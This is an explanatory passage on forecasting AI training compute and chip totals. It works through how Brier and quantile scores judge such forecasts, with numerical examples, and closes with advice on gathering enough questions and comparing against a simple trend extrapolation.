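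Strong demand would make an early spending slowdown less likely, and Epoch AI found in 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. The end of 2027 is a useful checkpoint for the training-run question. If the largest known run is still below 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP then, the largest run would have to grow at least 3.7-fold a year to reach 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A 35% forecast scores 0.12 if the answer is no and 0.42 if it is yes, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

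For a numerical forecast, the quantile score penalizes each quantile for its distance from the outcome:

outcome above the quantile: penalty = q × distance

outcome below the quantile: penalty = (1 − q) × distance

Here q is 0.1 for the 10th percentile, and distance is in orders of magnitude. If the chip total turns out to be 400 million, the forecast with 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of 250 million, 700 million and 1.6 billion gets penalties of 0.02, 0.12 and 0.06, for a total of 0.20. A more confident forecaster with the same median but a range of 600 to 800 million gets 0.31. If the total were exactly 700 million, the confident forecaster would have the lower penalty, 0.01 against 0.08, so a narrow range improves the score only when the outcome is close to it.

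It takes many questions to show whether a forecaster's ranges are the right width, and questions that depend on the same investment boom provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Asking about the same series every year gives feedback before 2030. Forecasters should also score a plain extension of the trend on the same questions, because a more complicated model is only worth using if it does better.
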